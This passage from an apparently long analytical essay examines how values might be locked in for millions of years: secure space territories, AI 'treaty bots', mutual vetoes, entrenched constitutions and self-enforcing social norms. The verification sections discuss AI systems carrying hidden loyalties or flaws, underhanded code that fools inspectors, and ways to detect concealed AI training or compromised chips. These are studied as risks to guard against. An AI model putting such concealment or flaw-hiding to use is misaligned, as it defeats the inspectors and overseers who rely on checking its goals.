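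Deliberate obstruction is more worrying. Forethought estimates that about a million tons of debris, with the worst mix of sizes and altitudes, could make conventional launches unfeasible unless rockets were better protected. Nearly 15,000 tons of human-made objects are in orbit now. Atmospheric drag would clear the smaller pieces, so the attacker would have to keep replacing them. Rockets could also carry shields. *Could Space Debris Block Access to Outer Space?*, a shorter version of the work, notes that there might be much better ways to prevent launches. Debris alone looks like a poor way to gain permanent control, but it might help a power that already had a self-sustaining settlement in space.

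If nobody wins in the Solar System, the race continues to other stars. MacAskill estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's output could send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies. At each star, settlers who arrived only a few years before the next fleet might not yet have strong defences, so reaching the star first might not be enough to hold it.

How people divided the stars would then determine whose values lasted. If the first to arrive kept what they found, the groups most powerful during early settlement would hold most of the territory forever. An auction would favour whoever was richest at the time. A more principled allocation could still be badly mistaken, and strong defences would make the mistake very hard to undo.

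A defence-dominant future might therefore need an enforcer at the beginning, to stop any one power from seizing the Sun's energy or attacking settlers before they could protect themselves. The enforcer could later retire without leaving the owners exposed, provided it actually gave up its power.

### Isolation by cosmic expansion

The expansion of the universe will eventually protect groups of galaxies from one another completely. Gravity holds each group together, but the space between groups is expanding at an accelerating rate. The gap between two groups will at some point grow faster than light can cross it. After that, no weapon or message that leaves one group can reach the other.

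Assadi puts this tens of billions of years away, citing Ord's *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021). The wait is longer for nearer groups. On the standard model of cosmic expansion, a group one billion light years away would become unreachable in about 50 billion years, and one ten million light years away in about 130 billion.

Isolation will not separate rivals within the same galaxy group. Gravity binds the Milky Way and Andromeda together, so their inhabitants could keep fighting indefinitely. Frozen values that depended on isolation would also have to last until it began, which would take tens of thousands of times longer than the million years that lock-in usually requires. But a group whose values had lasted until then would be safe from the rest of the universe, including from vacuum decay that began elsewhere.

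### One enforcer or many?

Secure borders don't stop the people inside them from changing their minds. If East wants to deny digital minds any standing forever, it still has to deal with reformers, disloyal officials and AI systems whose values drift. It might use the methods described for a dominant institution, such as stored minds and loyal AI police. Defence-dominance therefore replaces one global enforcer with many local ones, unless the owners are immortal and never change their minds.

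This is still an alternative to a central enforcer, because none of the local enforcers can command the others. It also produces a different kind of lock-in. Suppose an enforcer of either kind has a 90% chance of preserving its values for a million years. With one global enforcer, the whole world has a 90% chance of keeping the same values and a 10% chance of losing them everywhere. With a hundred equal territories whose enforcers fail independently, about 90 territories will probably keep their values and about 10 will not. The chance that all hundred keep them is less than 1 in 30,000.

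A world of secure territories could therefore preserve most of its original values while revising some of them. Defence-dominance makes the distribution of power hard to change, but each owner still decides how open its own values are to revision. It protects North's ability to reconsider the status of digital minds and also East's ability to refuse ever to reconsider it.

A strong defensive advantage would also make it harder for local enforcers to control their own territory. A star system that is easy to defend against foreigners is also easy to defend against its own capital. If East held a thousand systems and one rebelled, East could not easily retake it from outside. To keep its values everywhere, East would need a loyal enforcer in each system before the settlers became independent. Otherwise, strong defences might cause large territories to split into many small ones, each free to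 choose its own values.

Secure territory also protects terrible governments. One commenter on Carlsmith's talk notes that in a defence-dominated universe, others could not fight a just war to stop a distant civilisation from causing suffering on a vast scale. The commenter concludes that even such a universe might need competent, powerful government across space. A central enforcer might therefore be desirable even if locking in values did not require one.

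### What could cross a secure border?

Persuasion from abroad can change a territory's values even when no army can invade it, as the Soviet leaders' loss of faith in their system showed. A secure territory could resist such influence more easily than the Soviet Union could, because falling behind freer countries would no longer be dangerous. It could cut off contact and accept stagnation.

Trade can also shift power without a war. A territory that depended on a neighbour for something essential might have to change its laws to keep the supply. An owner might sell one star system after another until it had little left. A frozen constitution could forbid such sales and require self-sufficiency, but its people would then lose whatever they might have gained from trade.

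Software attacks are probably a more serious threat than invading fleets. Sending a fleet between galaxies takes enormous energy, but sending a signal takes little, and the signal travels at the speed of light. If an AI system enforced a territory's values, an attacker who found a flaw in the system might change those values without destroying anything. The danger would be greater if every site ran the same software.

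A territory could ignore messages, but it would still have to watch the sky for projectiles, so its sensors would process light that an enemy could have manipulated. Using simple software that only tracked moving objects and had no connection to the system that interpreted the constitution would give the enemy much less to attack.

Small self-replicating probes would combine software with physical invasion. Wiblin describes them as ideal for an attacker, because a probe that slipped through could build up forces inside the defender's galaxy, where distance would no longer protect anyone. The defender would need to monitor the whole galaxy almost perfectly, even under bombardment. If many independent owners shared that galaxy, a probe could build its forces in the territory of the owner with the weakest monitoring.

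## Could rivals bind one another permanently by treaty or veto?

Rivals could perhaps bind one another permanently by building AI systems that enforced a treaty against all of them, but those systems would be a central enforcer. Mutual vetoes can make a law almost as hard to change as such a treaty, without a central enforcer. Under either arrangement, the parties can normally revise the terms if they all agree.

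### Why rivals fail to settle

War is costly, so two rational states should always be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon gives two main reasons why they sometimes fail. States have private information that they are tempted to misrepresent, and they may be unable to commit to keeping a deal.

Suppose North and East dispute a region, and North would have a 60% chance of winning a war over it. Each side would lose the equivalent of a tenth of the region's value by fighting. North could then expect to gain 50% of that value from a war, and East 30%. Both would do better with any split that gave North between 50% and 70%.

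They may miss this range if they disagree about who would win. Before the war of 1904, Russia's leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, and they refused to compromise. Japan's chief of staff thought his side had about a 50 percent chance of winning if it attacked immediately. Japan had much better intelligence but could not share what it knew, because the Russians would have had no reason to believe it and revealing Japan's war plan would have made the plan less likely to work.

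Rivals who cannot commit to an agreement may go to war even when both sides know everything. Assadi illustrates this with the same 60% figure. Suppose that North and East agree on a 60–40 split, but controlling 60% of the region raises North's chance of winning a later war to 75%. North could then demand up to 85% of the region, because East could expect only 15% from fighting. If East foresees this, it will fight at once, while it can still expect 30%. Both sides would have preferred to keep the 60–40 split forever, but North could not commit to it.

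Fearon suggests that something like this happened in 1939, when Finland refused to give Stalin a few tiny islands, partly because it could not trust him to stop there. He adds that such a war can arise only under narrow conditions. If land can change hands in pieces small enough that each transfer barely affects the military odds, the two sides can adjust their bargain as they go.

Powell (2006) argues that disputes that seem impossible to settle because the prize can't be divided are also commitment problems. Rivals for a throne, for example, could draw lots, as long as the loser respected the result.

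Long horizons make the commitment problem worse. In Fearon's model of preventive war, a rising state's chance of winning is about to increase permanently from *p*₁ to *p*₂. The other state would lose *c* by fighting, and both value next year at a fraction *δ* of this year. The declining state attacks now if

*δp*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − *δ*)².

The right-hand side shrinks towards zero as states become more patient. If North's chance of winning were about to rise from 60% to 62%, and both sides valued next year at 99% of this year, East would attack even if its losses from the war equalled ten years' worth of everything in dispute. The model makes war look unusually attractive because it assumes the winner gets its way forever. But powers that want to fix values for millions of years might see their choice in much the same way.

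People who deal with each other repeatedly often avoid cheating because they expect retaliation. Fearon compares rival states to two gunslingers who would each like to shoot the other in the back. The threat of retaliation cannot deter either of them if the victim of the first betrayal would not survive to retaliate.

### Treaties with their own enforcers

States can make promises more credible by putting something at stake. Assadi mentions a proposal by Jon Hovi and colleagues for countries to deposit large sums that they would forfeit if they broke an environmental treaty. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) explains why such measures might fail if AI could give one country overwhelming power. A sum that is enormous today might be trivial to an economy transformed by AI, and the country's leaders or aims might change once domination became possible. Patell and Guest are more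 hopeful about temporary reassurance, because other countries may only need it until they catch up, whereas a permanent settlement would have to last through every later shift in power.

In their report for Forethought, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that AI could solve the commitment problem directly. Rivals could design AI systems that embody a compromise between their values, then give those systems the military power to enforce it. Assadi, following Bostrom and Shulman, calls such enforcers "treaty bots". MacAskill's essay for Forethought describes a version in which every military and law-enforcement AI in the participating countries is aligned with the treaty.

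Suppose North, East and South agree that nobody may torture digital minds, but that each bloc may otherwise treat them as it likes. They could proceed as follows:

1. Negotiators settle the terms and work through as many difficult cases as they can.
2. Engineers from all three blocs build an AI system whose goal is to uphold those terms.
3. Each bloc inspects the system with its own tools, looking for hidden loyalties.
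4. The blocs replace their armies and police with AI systems that put the treaty above any government's orders, and inspectors from the other blocs check them.
5. The blocs archive the original system, as a dominant institution would archive its founders' minds, and consult it in later disputes.

North could still grow stronger than East, but its own army would refuse to enforce new demands. East could therefore make concessions without fearing that North would use them to extract more.

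The fourth step would be dangerous because if North replaced its old army first, East could attack before replacing its own. The blocs might convert their forces a little at a time, checking one another at every stage, much as Fearon's states can avoid war by trading land in small pieces. This would work only if no small group of unconverted weapons could win a war by itself.

 

Even with better enforcement, the parties would still have to agree on terms, and the same technology can make bargaining more dangerous. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that credible commitments can also enable extortion and brinkmanship. For example, East might bind its army to fight unless it received 60% of the region. If North had already made the same commitment, the two demands could not both be met and neither side could back down.

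### Can rivals check each other's systems?

A treaty bot is safe only if no party has hidden a flaw in it. In the 2015 Underhanded C Contest, programmers competed to write innocent-looking code that secretly misbehaves. The code was supposed to tell a nuclear disarmament inspector whether an object was a real warhead without revealing the detailed measurements. The winner, Linus Åkesson, wrote a short, readable program that could pass a fake warhead as a real one. A country could use such a program to get credit for disarming while keeping its weapons. NTI's *“Underhanded C” Contest Highlights Challenges For Nuclear Arms Control Verification Technologies* adds that no standards existed for writing or reviewing code of this kind.

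Assadi reports a partial answer from the researcher Lennart Heim, which is that the trick might have failed in a programming language that allows mathematical proofs of what a program does. But the parties could still misunderstand what they had proved. A treaty bot would also be much harder to inspect than a short program. Assadi notes that if it resembled today's neural networks, its code might be no easier to understand than a brain.

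Recent research on AI agreements mostly addresses the easier problem of determining whether a country is secretly training or running AI systems. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) explains that states may refuse to limit their own AI unless they can trust that others are doing the same. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that a state might spend billions of dollars to cheat.

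Inspectors could begin with existing methods. Seven of the eight proposals compared in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) include on-site inspectors. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as usable now, but cites an assessment that the most demanding audits, designed to catch active deception, are not yet feasible.

Other methods would monitor a data centre from outside its chips. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes using a power meter to look for the regular rhythm of training in a centre whose operator claims only to be running finished models. Over a long training run, this method caught most attempts at concealment within a day. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a digital fingerprint of all data entering or leaving a cluster, so that the operator can later show that its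 declared work accounts for the traffic. Neither method would find a data centre that the inspectors did not know about.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) goes further and proposes chips that could enforce rules automatically. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider how rivals could trust such chips. Two blocs could each supply a security processor for the same device, which would lock if the processors disagreed. A hidden flaw in one processor would then be useless unless the other shared it. The blocs would still need a tamper-proof case that both trusted, perhaps one bloc's case inside the other's.

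Aarne and Petrie also suggest testing one finished chip in every thousand. If a cheat slipped 1,000 compromised chips into production, the chance of testing at least one would be

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

But a cheat might need only one compromised chip to smuggle a powerful model out of the system. This test would have just a 0.1% chance of selecting that chip, so other safeguards would have to catch the cases it missed.

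These methods could make a treaty lasting years or decades much more practical. But they provide little evidence that rivals could verify an AI system's goals, which a permanent treaty bot would require. Inspectors who approved a flawed bot might also be unable to replace it, because it would control the weapons they needed to do so.

### Would a treaty bot be a central enforcer?

A treaty bot would count as a central enforcer because it could stop any of the three blocs from breaking the treaty. This would be true even though it had no ruler. All three blocs would have helped to choose its goals, and North could not order it to attack East. If its powers were broad enough, it might also meet Bostrom's definition of a singleton.

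Spreading the enforcers among the blocs would make little difference. In MacAskill's version, each country could keep its own army, but all the armies would serve the same treaty. Together they would form one enforcer, like the nightwatchmen on separate space probes.

A treaty without a joint enforcer would have to make cheating unattractive in some other way. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a ban on superintelligence might need little enforcement, because a race to build it would endanger everyone. States that understood the danger would not want to race if they had even limited trust that others were holding back. That could sustain a ban while the danger remained, but a state that learned to build superintelligence safely would have a new reason to defect.

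Victims can also stop cheats themselves. Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) explains that at the Alanya fishery, a fisher who took someone else's spot would probably meet its rightful user, who had every reason to defend it. The other fishers would support that user because they wanted to protect their own turns at the good spots. The fishers settled the few violations at the local coffee house. The state still had a minor role, since the fishers left a copy of their list of spots with the mayor and the police.

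Agreements that the parties enforce themselves can last. In the Swiss village of Törbel, Ostrom found a rule dating from 1517 that nobody may send more cows to the summer pasture than they can feed through the winter. But grazing an extra cow did not give a villager power over the others. Mutual policing works when each violation is small and its victims can respond. Rival blocs could use it to protect their values if no violation could give one of them a decisive advantage, which would require something like secure borders in a world where defence is easier than attack.

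### Freezing by mutual veto

Rivals can also freeze a law by giving one another a veto over changes to it. The political scientist George Tsebelis, in *Veto Players* (2002), defines a veto player as someone whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo. Policies generally become harder to change as the number of veto players grows and their preferences diverge.

Suppose three blocs can each veto changes to the legal protection of digital minds. On a scale of protection from 0 to 10, East prefers 2, South prefers 5 and North prefers 8, and each bloc always favours a law closer to its own ideal. If the law stands at 3, East will veto any increase, while South and North will veto any decrease. If it stands anywhere from 2 to 8, at least one bloc will veto any change.

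| Present law | North rules alone | Majority vote | Unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves to 8 | Moves to 5 | Moves to between 2 and 3 |
| 3 | Moves to 8 | Moves to 5 | Stays at 3 |
| 6 | Moves to 8 | Moves to 5 | Stays at 6 |
| 9 | Moves to 8 | Moves to 5 | Moves to between 7 and 8 |

A law can be harder to change when several powers hold vetoes than when one ruler decides alone. A lone ruler who prefers 8 would move the law from 3 at once, and could move it again after any change of mind. Three powers with vetoes could leave it at 3 indefinitely, even though none of them thinks 3 is best.

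Fritz Scharpf's *The Joint-Decision Trap* (1988) describes a real version of this. In West Germany and the European Community, many central decisions required unanimous or nearly unanimous agreement among the member governments. When they could not agree, existing policies usually continued, even if they worked badly. The governments were also reluctant to change the voting rules, because that would mean giving up their own vetoes. The trap can be escaped, however. The Single European Act, which took effect in 1987, replaced unanimity with qualified majority voting on much single-market legislation, and every member government agreed to it.

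Rivals can also get around a veto by trading concessions on different issues. North might offer East territory in return for better treatment of digital minds. East's veto would freeze the law only if East refused every offer North was willing to make.

North's veto also protects nobody within East's borders if East can ignore the common law there. The parties could build the veto into their machines, so that certain weapons or computers worked only with everyone's permission. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) mentions proposals in which countries hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure and can halt its use. No ruler would have to enforce such a veto, but the parties would still need to stop anyone from building machines without it.

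Powers outside the arrangement can also threaten it. In Poland-Lithuania, a single member of parliament could veto legislation and end the session. Russia, which benefited from having a weak neighbour, guaranteed this rule in 1768 as part of a set of supposedly unchangeable laws. The Poles abolished the veto in 1791, Russia invaded the following year, and by 1795 Russia, Prussia and Austria had divided the whole country among themselves. The veto had helped preserve the old constitution but had also left the state less able to defend itself.

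### How long do entrenched laws last?

Some constitutions forbid amendments to particular rules. Germany's Basic Law of 1949 protects human dignity, democracy and the federal system in this way. But its final article allows the German people to replace it with a freely adopted constitution.

Courts can also undo a rule that legislators cannot amend. The Honduran constitution of 1982 forbade amendments to its ban on presidential re-election and required the removal of any official who proposed changing it. In 2015 the country's Supreme Court declared the ban inapplicable, and the sitting president won re-election two years later. The treaty bots' stored originals are meant to prevent this kind of reinterpretation.

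A more successful example is the rule in the United States Constitution that no state can lose its equal vote in the Senate without its consent. The rule has survived since 1789, although California now has more than sixty times as many people as Wyoming. Small states have a veto and a lasting reason to use it. But the federal government enforces the Constitution, so the case does not show that vetoes can work without an enforcer.

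Constitutions usually don't last long. In *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton estimated that national constitutions adopted since 1789 have a life expectancy of about 19 years. That implies a replacement risk of very roughly 4% or 5% a year, which is tens of thousands of times too high for an institution meant to last a million years.

Constitutions that were easier to amend also tended to last longer. A rigid constitution may block small changes until its opponents replace the whole document. This is good evidence that legal entrenchment alone does not freeze values for long. It is weaker evidence about treaty bots, which could prevent the coups, revolutions and politically convenient court rulings that have ended earlier constitutions.

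### Revision by consent

Even treaties that look permanent normally have a way out. Finke explains that under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the parties can end a treaty at any time if they all consent. Many treaties also let a single state withdraw. Finke recommends keeping a withdrawal option in an agreement to limit AI, because states may refuse to join, or may cheat, if they cannot leave when their assessment of the risks changes.

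An AI-enforced treaty that kept the usual rule would therefore be only partially entrenched. The bot would stop North from breaking the treaty alone, but it would allow a change if North, East and South all agreed to it. Hard freezing would occur only if the parties built a bot that ignored even their unanimous instructions, or if their preferences remained so divided that they never agreed on a change.

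The parties might have reason to forbid even changes that everybody wants. East might fear that North would one day use threats or manipulation to obtain its consent, or it might distrust its own successors. A bot that tried to accept only genuine consent would have to distinguish persuasion from manipulation, so the parties might prefer a bot that accepted no changes at all.

Veto holders could stay divided for a very long time even if nobody locks in their preferences. As a crude model, suppose that once a century each veto holder forms a new preference, independently of the others, and is equally likely to want more or less protection for digital minds. With *n* veto holders, the chance that they all want to change the law in the same direction in a given century is 2 × (½)*ⁿ*.

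| Veto holders | Chance of agreement in a given century | Expected agreements in a million years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 2,500 |
| 10 | 0.2% | 20 |
| 20 | 0.0002% | 0.02 |

Twenty powers that each kept changing their minds independently would probably never change the law. But real powers would tend to change their minds together, because they would hear the same arguments, copy one another and respond to the same events. If East came to prefer 6, South 7 and North 9, none of them would still defend a law at 3, and they could raise it to at least 6 without breaking any rule.

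A veto could become permanent by accident if one of its holders disappeared. Suppose the bot required South's consent, but South's government had collapsed and no successor could prove its right to act. North and East could not then change the law, even if they agreed.

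## Can social norms last with nobody in charge?

Social norms can last for thousands of years with nobody in charge, as long as people who break them can expect trouble from everyone else. Unlike a treaty, such a norm needs no signatories, and perhaps nobody could repeal it. But it depends on what people expect of one another, which can change quickly.

### How punishment holds a norm in place

In *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups* (1992), the anthropologist Robert Boyd and the ecologist Peter Richerson showed that mutual punishment can make almost any behaviour stable, whether or not it benefits the group.

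Suppose that each person loses 2 points by following a norm, and that anyone who breaks it loses 5 points times the share of people who punish. If everyone punishes, a violator loses 5 points, so even someone who hates the norm will comply. If only 30% punish, a violator loses 1.5 points, and people will start to ignore the norm. The norm holds while more than 40% punish. This calculation is the same whatever the norm requires, whether it demands kindness to digital minds or forbids anyone to speak to them.

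Punishing people also burdens the punisher, so each person would rather leave it to others. Boyd and Richerson suggest that people might punish those who fail to punish, then those who fail to punish these non-punishers, and so on. Henrich and Boyd (2001), in *Why People Punish Defectors*, consider this endless chain unrealistic and show that a slight tendency to copy the majority can replace most of it.

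In their model, people mostly copy whoever is doing best but give some weight to whatever is most common. Without punishment, that second weight would have to exceed one half to sustain a costly practice, and a society that conformist would hardly ever adopt anything new. Once nearly everyone complies and punishes, the weight needed to keep them punishing is only about

(chance of breaking the norm by mistake) × (cost of punishing ÷ cost of being punished).

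If people slip 1% of the time, and punishers lose a fifth as much as the people they punish, a weight of 0.2% is enough. When nearly everyone obeys, punishers rarely have to act, so they lose almost nothing by being willing to punish. Their losses become large if many people break the norm at once.

Experiments confirm that people will punish one another into doing something useless. In *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms*, Abbink, Gangadharan and colleagues (2017) put people in groups of four and let them contribute money to a common fund. Every unit contributed returned only 0.8 units to the group, so everyone did best if nobody contributed. People contributed an average of 0.7 units a round when they could not punish and 3.4 when they could. Most of the punishment fell on those who gave little. In a follow-up, more than half of the participants rated giving nothing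 as very inappropriate, and those who had seen more punishment condemned the failure to give more strongly.

The experiment lasted only twenty rounds, and the norm showed signs of weakening. People who had seen how earlier games went were somewhat more tolerant of giving nothing.

### Caste

*The Economics of Caste and of the Rat Race* (Akerlof, 1976) models a society that treats anyone who breaks the caste code as an outcaste, along with anyone who deals with an outcaste. Suppose a merchant could earn 10 more a year by hiring the best worker regardless of caste, but would lose trade worth 100 if everyone shunned the merchant for it. Hiring that worker pays only if the merchant keeps more than 90% of the trade, so nearly everyone would have to ignore the code at the same time. People therefore comply even if none of them likes the code.

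Akerlof (1980) found in *A theory of social custom* that a custom that hurts the individuals who follow it can persist without erosion if breaking it damages their reputation. The same society could also settle into a state where nobody follows the custom.

Punishment can come from a person's own group. The economist Choy notes that caste members who break the rules on mixing are considered polluted and must be ritually purified before their community fully accepts them again. Purification gives offenders a way back, which may stop a growing population of outcastes from forming their own society. Choy's *Constructing Social Division to Support Cooperation* (2015) uses a model to show that divisions between groups can arise without any outside cause, because people who deal with other groups are harder to hold to their promises within their own. The model implies that better formal contracts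 might make the divisions disappear.

Genetic evidence gives a rough idea of how long endogamy, the caste system's practice of marrying only within one's own group, has lasted. In *Genetic Evidence for Recent Population Mixture in India*, Moorjani, Thangaraj and colleagues (2013) studied 73 groups from the Indian subcontinent and dated the mixing of two ancestral populations to between about 1,900 and 4,200 years ago. Mixing then became rare, even between closely related groups, because people had begun to practice endogamy. A much larger study of 2,762 genomes, *50,000 years of Evolutionary History of India*, also found a major shift to endogamy after the mixing.

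Some groups have closely followed a rule of marrying only within the group. The Hindu (2013) reported an estimate that the Vysya of Andhra Pradesh had experienced negligible gene flow from their neighbours for 3,000 years. If even 1% of the parents in each generation had come from outside, outsiders would have supplied about 70% of the group's ancestry over that period, which is about 120 generations.

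The dates are uncertain. Basu, Sarkar-Roy and Majumder (2016) estimated that most of the upper-caste populations they studied became endogamous about 70 generations (roughly 1,575 years) ago. *Y-STR Haplogroup Diversity in the Jat Population Reveals Several Different Ancient Origins* mentions an estimate that puts the change much later. As Swaveda's *What changed?* (2026) points out, the genetic record shows that mixing largely stopped but not why.

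States may have helped establish and maintain caste divisions. Basu and colleagues connect the end of mixing between groups with the Gupta emperors, who ruled much of India from the fourth to the sixth century. Hiroshi Fukazawa described how the Maratha government in the eighteenth century punished breaches of caste rules and supervised the readmission of outcastes. In *Merchants of Virtue* (2023), Divya Cherian describes a similar use of state power in the kingdom of Marwar. Nicholas Dirks argues that British rule turned many different local identities into the single system now called caste. Discover's *Indo-Aryans, Dravidians, and waves of admixture (migration?)* replies that some castes are probably recent constructions, but others have genetic roots going back thousands of years.

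Caste is a good example of enforcement without a central government, though the historians' evidence makes it a poor example of enforcement without any government. For most of this period, no state ruled the entire subcontinent, and endogamy continued as kingdoms rose and fell. Endogamy has also survived under a state that does not support it. India's 1950 constitution abolished untouchability, and the law allows people to marry outside their caste, but only about 5% of marriages in a 2011–12 national survey were between castes.

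Endogamy is also only one rule, and a practice can outlast the ranking of groups that once went with it. The Vysya seem to have changed their place in the hierarchy over the past few hundred years while still marrying among themselves.

Two thousand years is strong evidence that people can entrench a norm without a central enforcer, but little evidence about whether the norm could last a million years. If each of the 73 groups had kept the rule for 1,900 years and their histories were independent, they would provide about 139,000 years of observation with no collapse. Even if the risk of collapse were as high as 1 in 46,000 a year, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing no collapse in that time. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, a norm needs a risk about thirty times lower. Real groups also influenced one another, and the sample would omit any group that had abandoned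 the rule and dissolved into its neighbours.

### Footbinding

Chinese families bound their daughters' feet for about a thousand years and then largely stopped within a generation. In *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation*, the political scientist Gerry Mackie (1996) explains both facts with one model. He argues that families bound feet because they thought no respectable man would marry a woman with natural feet. A family that stopped alone would ruin its daughter's marriage prospects, even if every other family privately wanted to stop too.

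The practice began around the imperial court, where powerful men kept many wives and concubines and wanted to control them. Lower ranks copied it to help their daughters marry upwards. It then continued among ordinary families who had no such reason for it.

China's Manchu rulers tried to ban footbinding in 1665, with severe penalties, and failed completely. Another edict failed in 1847. Although the government had an army to enforce these bans, millions of parents kept up the practice because they were concerned about their daughters' marriage prospects.

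Missionaries founded a society against footbinding in 1874, and much larger national societies followed in the 1890s. Their members pledged not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. Daughters with unbound feet could therefore marry other members' sons. In Tinghsien, a conservative rural area south of Beijing, the rate of footbinding fell from 99% in 1889 to 94% in 1899 and to zero in 1919.

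Mackie's model distinguishes the number of families who must pledge to give up footbinding before pledging is worthwhile from the number needed to lead everybody else to give it up. Let *s* be the share of families who choose natural feet. Suppose that binding is worth 2*s* to a family and natural feet are worth 10*s* − 2, and that a campaign about the harm of binding then lowers the value of binding by 0.5 and raises the value of natural feet by 0.5.

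| | Before the campaign | After the campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Share who must pledge to be no worse off than when everyone binds | 20% | 10% |
| Share at which all other families prefer natural feet | 25% | 12.5% |

At first, a society made up of 20% of families can protect its own members but cannot change how other families behave. The campaign lowers the tipping point to well below 20%, and the other families then follow without being forced.

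The anthropologist Hill Gates argues instead that footbinding declined when cheap factory cloth made it unprofitable for girls to spin and weave at home, which they could do with bound feet. Almost none of the people Gates surveyed remembered any propaganda against footbinding. Mackie replies that the two accounts are compatible and that reformers may have influenced the countryside indirectly. The speed of the collapse fits Mackie's model well, but it does not show whether pledges or factories started it. The cause matters for lock-in because at technological maturity new inventions would no longer disrupt norms, but people could still pledge to abandon them.

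The pledge has some independent support. Mackie later learned that villagers in Senegal, who had not heard of the theory, had used the same technique to end female genital cutting, and that nearby villages were copying them. Many people can also want to stop long before anyone acts on it. In a 1980 survey of 110 Somali university students, which Mackie cites, about 60% of each sex wanted to abolish the practice, but 66% of the women and half of the men still planned it for their own daughters.

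Some norms also last because people don't see an alternative. The Bambara of Mali believed that contact with a woman who had not undergone genital cutting could kill a man, so nobody wanted to test the belief. Mackie calls such beliefs traps. People may need to learn that others live differently before they can consider a pledge, so a society with no outsiders might keep such a norm for much longer.

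### How long before a convention tips?

Evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread through a population, gives a more exact account of permanence. Two 1993 papers, *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* by Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob and *The Evolution of Conventions* by Peyton Young, model people who usually do whatever is best given what others have been doing, but occasionally do something else at random. The convention nearly always recovers from these deviations, but very rarely, so many people deviate around the same time that the others do better by joining them, and the population moves to a new convention.

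Suppose that everyone who follows the norm from the earlier example also punishes those who break it, and that each person independently has a 5% chance of breaking it in any year. The norm fails if at least 60% of people break it in the same year when following it lowers a person's payoff by 2, or at least 40% when following it lowers the payoff by 3.

| Population | Average wait if the norm costs 2 | Average wait if the norm costs 3 |
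|---|---|---|
| 10 | 360,000 years | 970 years |
| 20 | 47 billion years | 350,000 years |
| 50 | 6 × 10²⁵ years | 10 trillion years |

Both norms eventually fail, but they can last much longer than lock-in requires. In theory, a village of fifty could keep either norm until long after the Sun has burned out.

A norm that fails can also come back. In the population of twenty, the norm that costs 2 would return after an average of 350,000 years, because only 40% of people need to adopt it by chance. It would then last another 47 billion years. The population would follow it more than 99.99% of the time, whatever its members did at the start. The norm that costs 3 would be absent for almost all of history. In these models, the convention that best withstands deviations therefore tends to prevail over a long enough period, and it need not be the one people started with or would prefer.

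How long a norm lasts depends heavily on who deals with whom. Glenn Ellison showed in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination* (1993) that change can be far quicker when people respond only to their neighbours. Suppose 1,000 people stand in a ring, and only the two people next to someone can punish them. Each person loses 3 by following the norm and has a 0.1% chance of breaking it in any year. If two neighbours break it together, each has only one punisher left and expects a penalty of 2.5, which is less than they would lose by following the norm again. The people on either side of them are then in the same position, so the change spreads around the ring. This would start about once in a thousand years. If all 1,000 people could punish one another, 400 would have to break the norm in the same year for the change to spread, and the average wait would exceed 10⁹⁰⁰ years.

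Ellison (2000) showed that conventions also change faster when they can do so in stages. A society that forbids marriage between castes might never jump straight to free choice, but it could allow marriage between two similar castes, get used to that, and then allow a little more.

The enormous waiting times depend on the doubtful assumption that people deviate independently. People hear the same news, suffer the same famines and sign the same pledges, which can lead them to deviate together. If an event that persuades 60% of the population to break the norm happens about once in a thousand years, the norm will last about a thousand years, however large the population is. Footbinding ended this way, when families deliberately abandoned it together.

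### Experiments with populations of AI agents

AI agents can also form conventions without a coordinator. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2025), Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli formed populations of 24 to 200 agents, using four language models released in 2023 and 2024. They repeatedly paired agents at random and asked each to choose a name from a short list, typically of ten. Both agents gained points if their choices matched and lost points otherwise. Each agent remembered only its own last few encounters, and nobody told it that it belonged to a larger population.

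The populations of agents soon settled on a single name. They also favoured certain names, even when individual agents without any history showed no preference. This bias came from the agents' interactions, so testing each agent separately would not have revealed it.

The researchers then added agents that always used a different name. Once there were enough of them, the rest of the population switched. The number needed varied widely between models and depended on how strongly the population favoured the name it already had. In a similar experiment with people, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) found that a committed minority of about 25% was usually enough to overturn a convention in groups of 20 to 30.

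These experiments are good evidence that AI agents can coordinate without a leader and that determined minorities can overturn a convention, but they are much weaker evidence about values. The names were meaningless, only points depended on them, and agents that remembered only a few encounters could not have become very attached to any of them. The researchers also introduced the minorities themselves, so the results do not show how often one would form on its own.

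Short simulations, even realistic ones, can also miss a small risk of collapse. If a convention survived 100 runs of 100 rounds each, its risk of collapse could still be as high as 0.03% a round without making that result very surprising. At that rate, it would collapse about 300 times in a million rounds.

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), by Tianyi Qiu and colleagues, examines a slower process that involves people as well as AI. Language models learn opinions from what people write and repeat them to users, whose writing then helps train the next models. Qiu and colleagues suggest that this loop could reduce the variety of people's beliefs and entrench false ones. They studied it with a mathematical model of agents who trust one another's opinions, simulations in which language models played the users, and records of real ChatGPT conversations. In the real conversations, the variety of concepts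 fell suddenly after the release of new versions of the model and stayed lower.

The feedback loop would produce this result, but it could have other causes. A new version might attract different users, or people might start using it for different tasks. Conversations can also cover a narrower range of concepts without people's values narrowing. The loop is not entirely decentralised either, because a few companies choose what their models learn from and could add variety. The study is better evidence that popular AI systems could entrench opinions for some years than that anyone's values could become permanent.

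### Would agents that never die or drift keep a norm forever?

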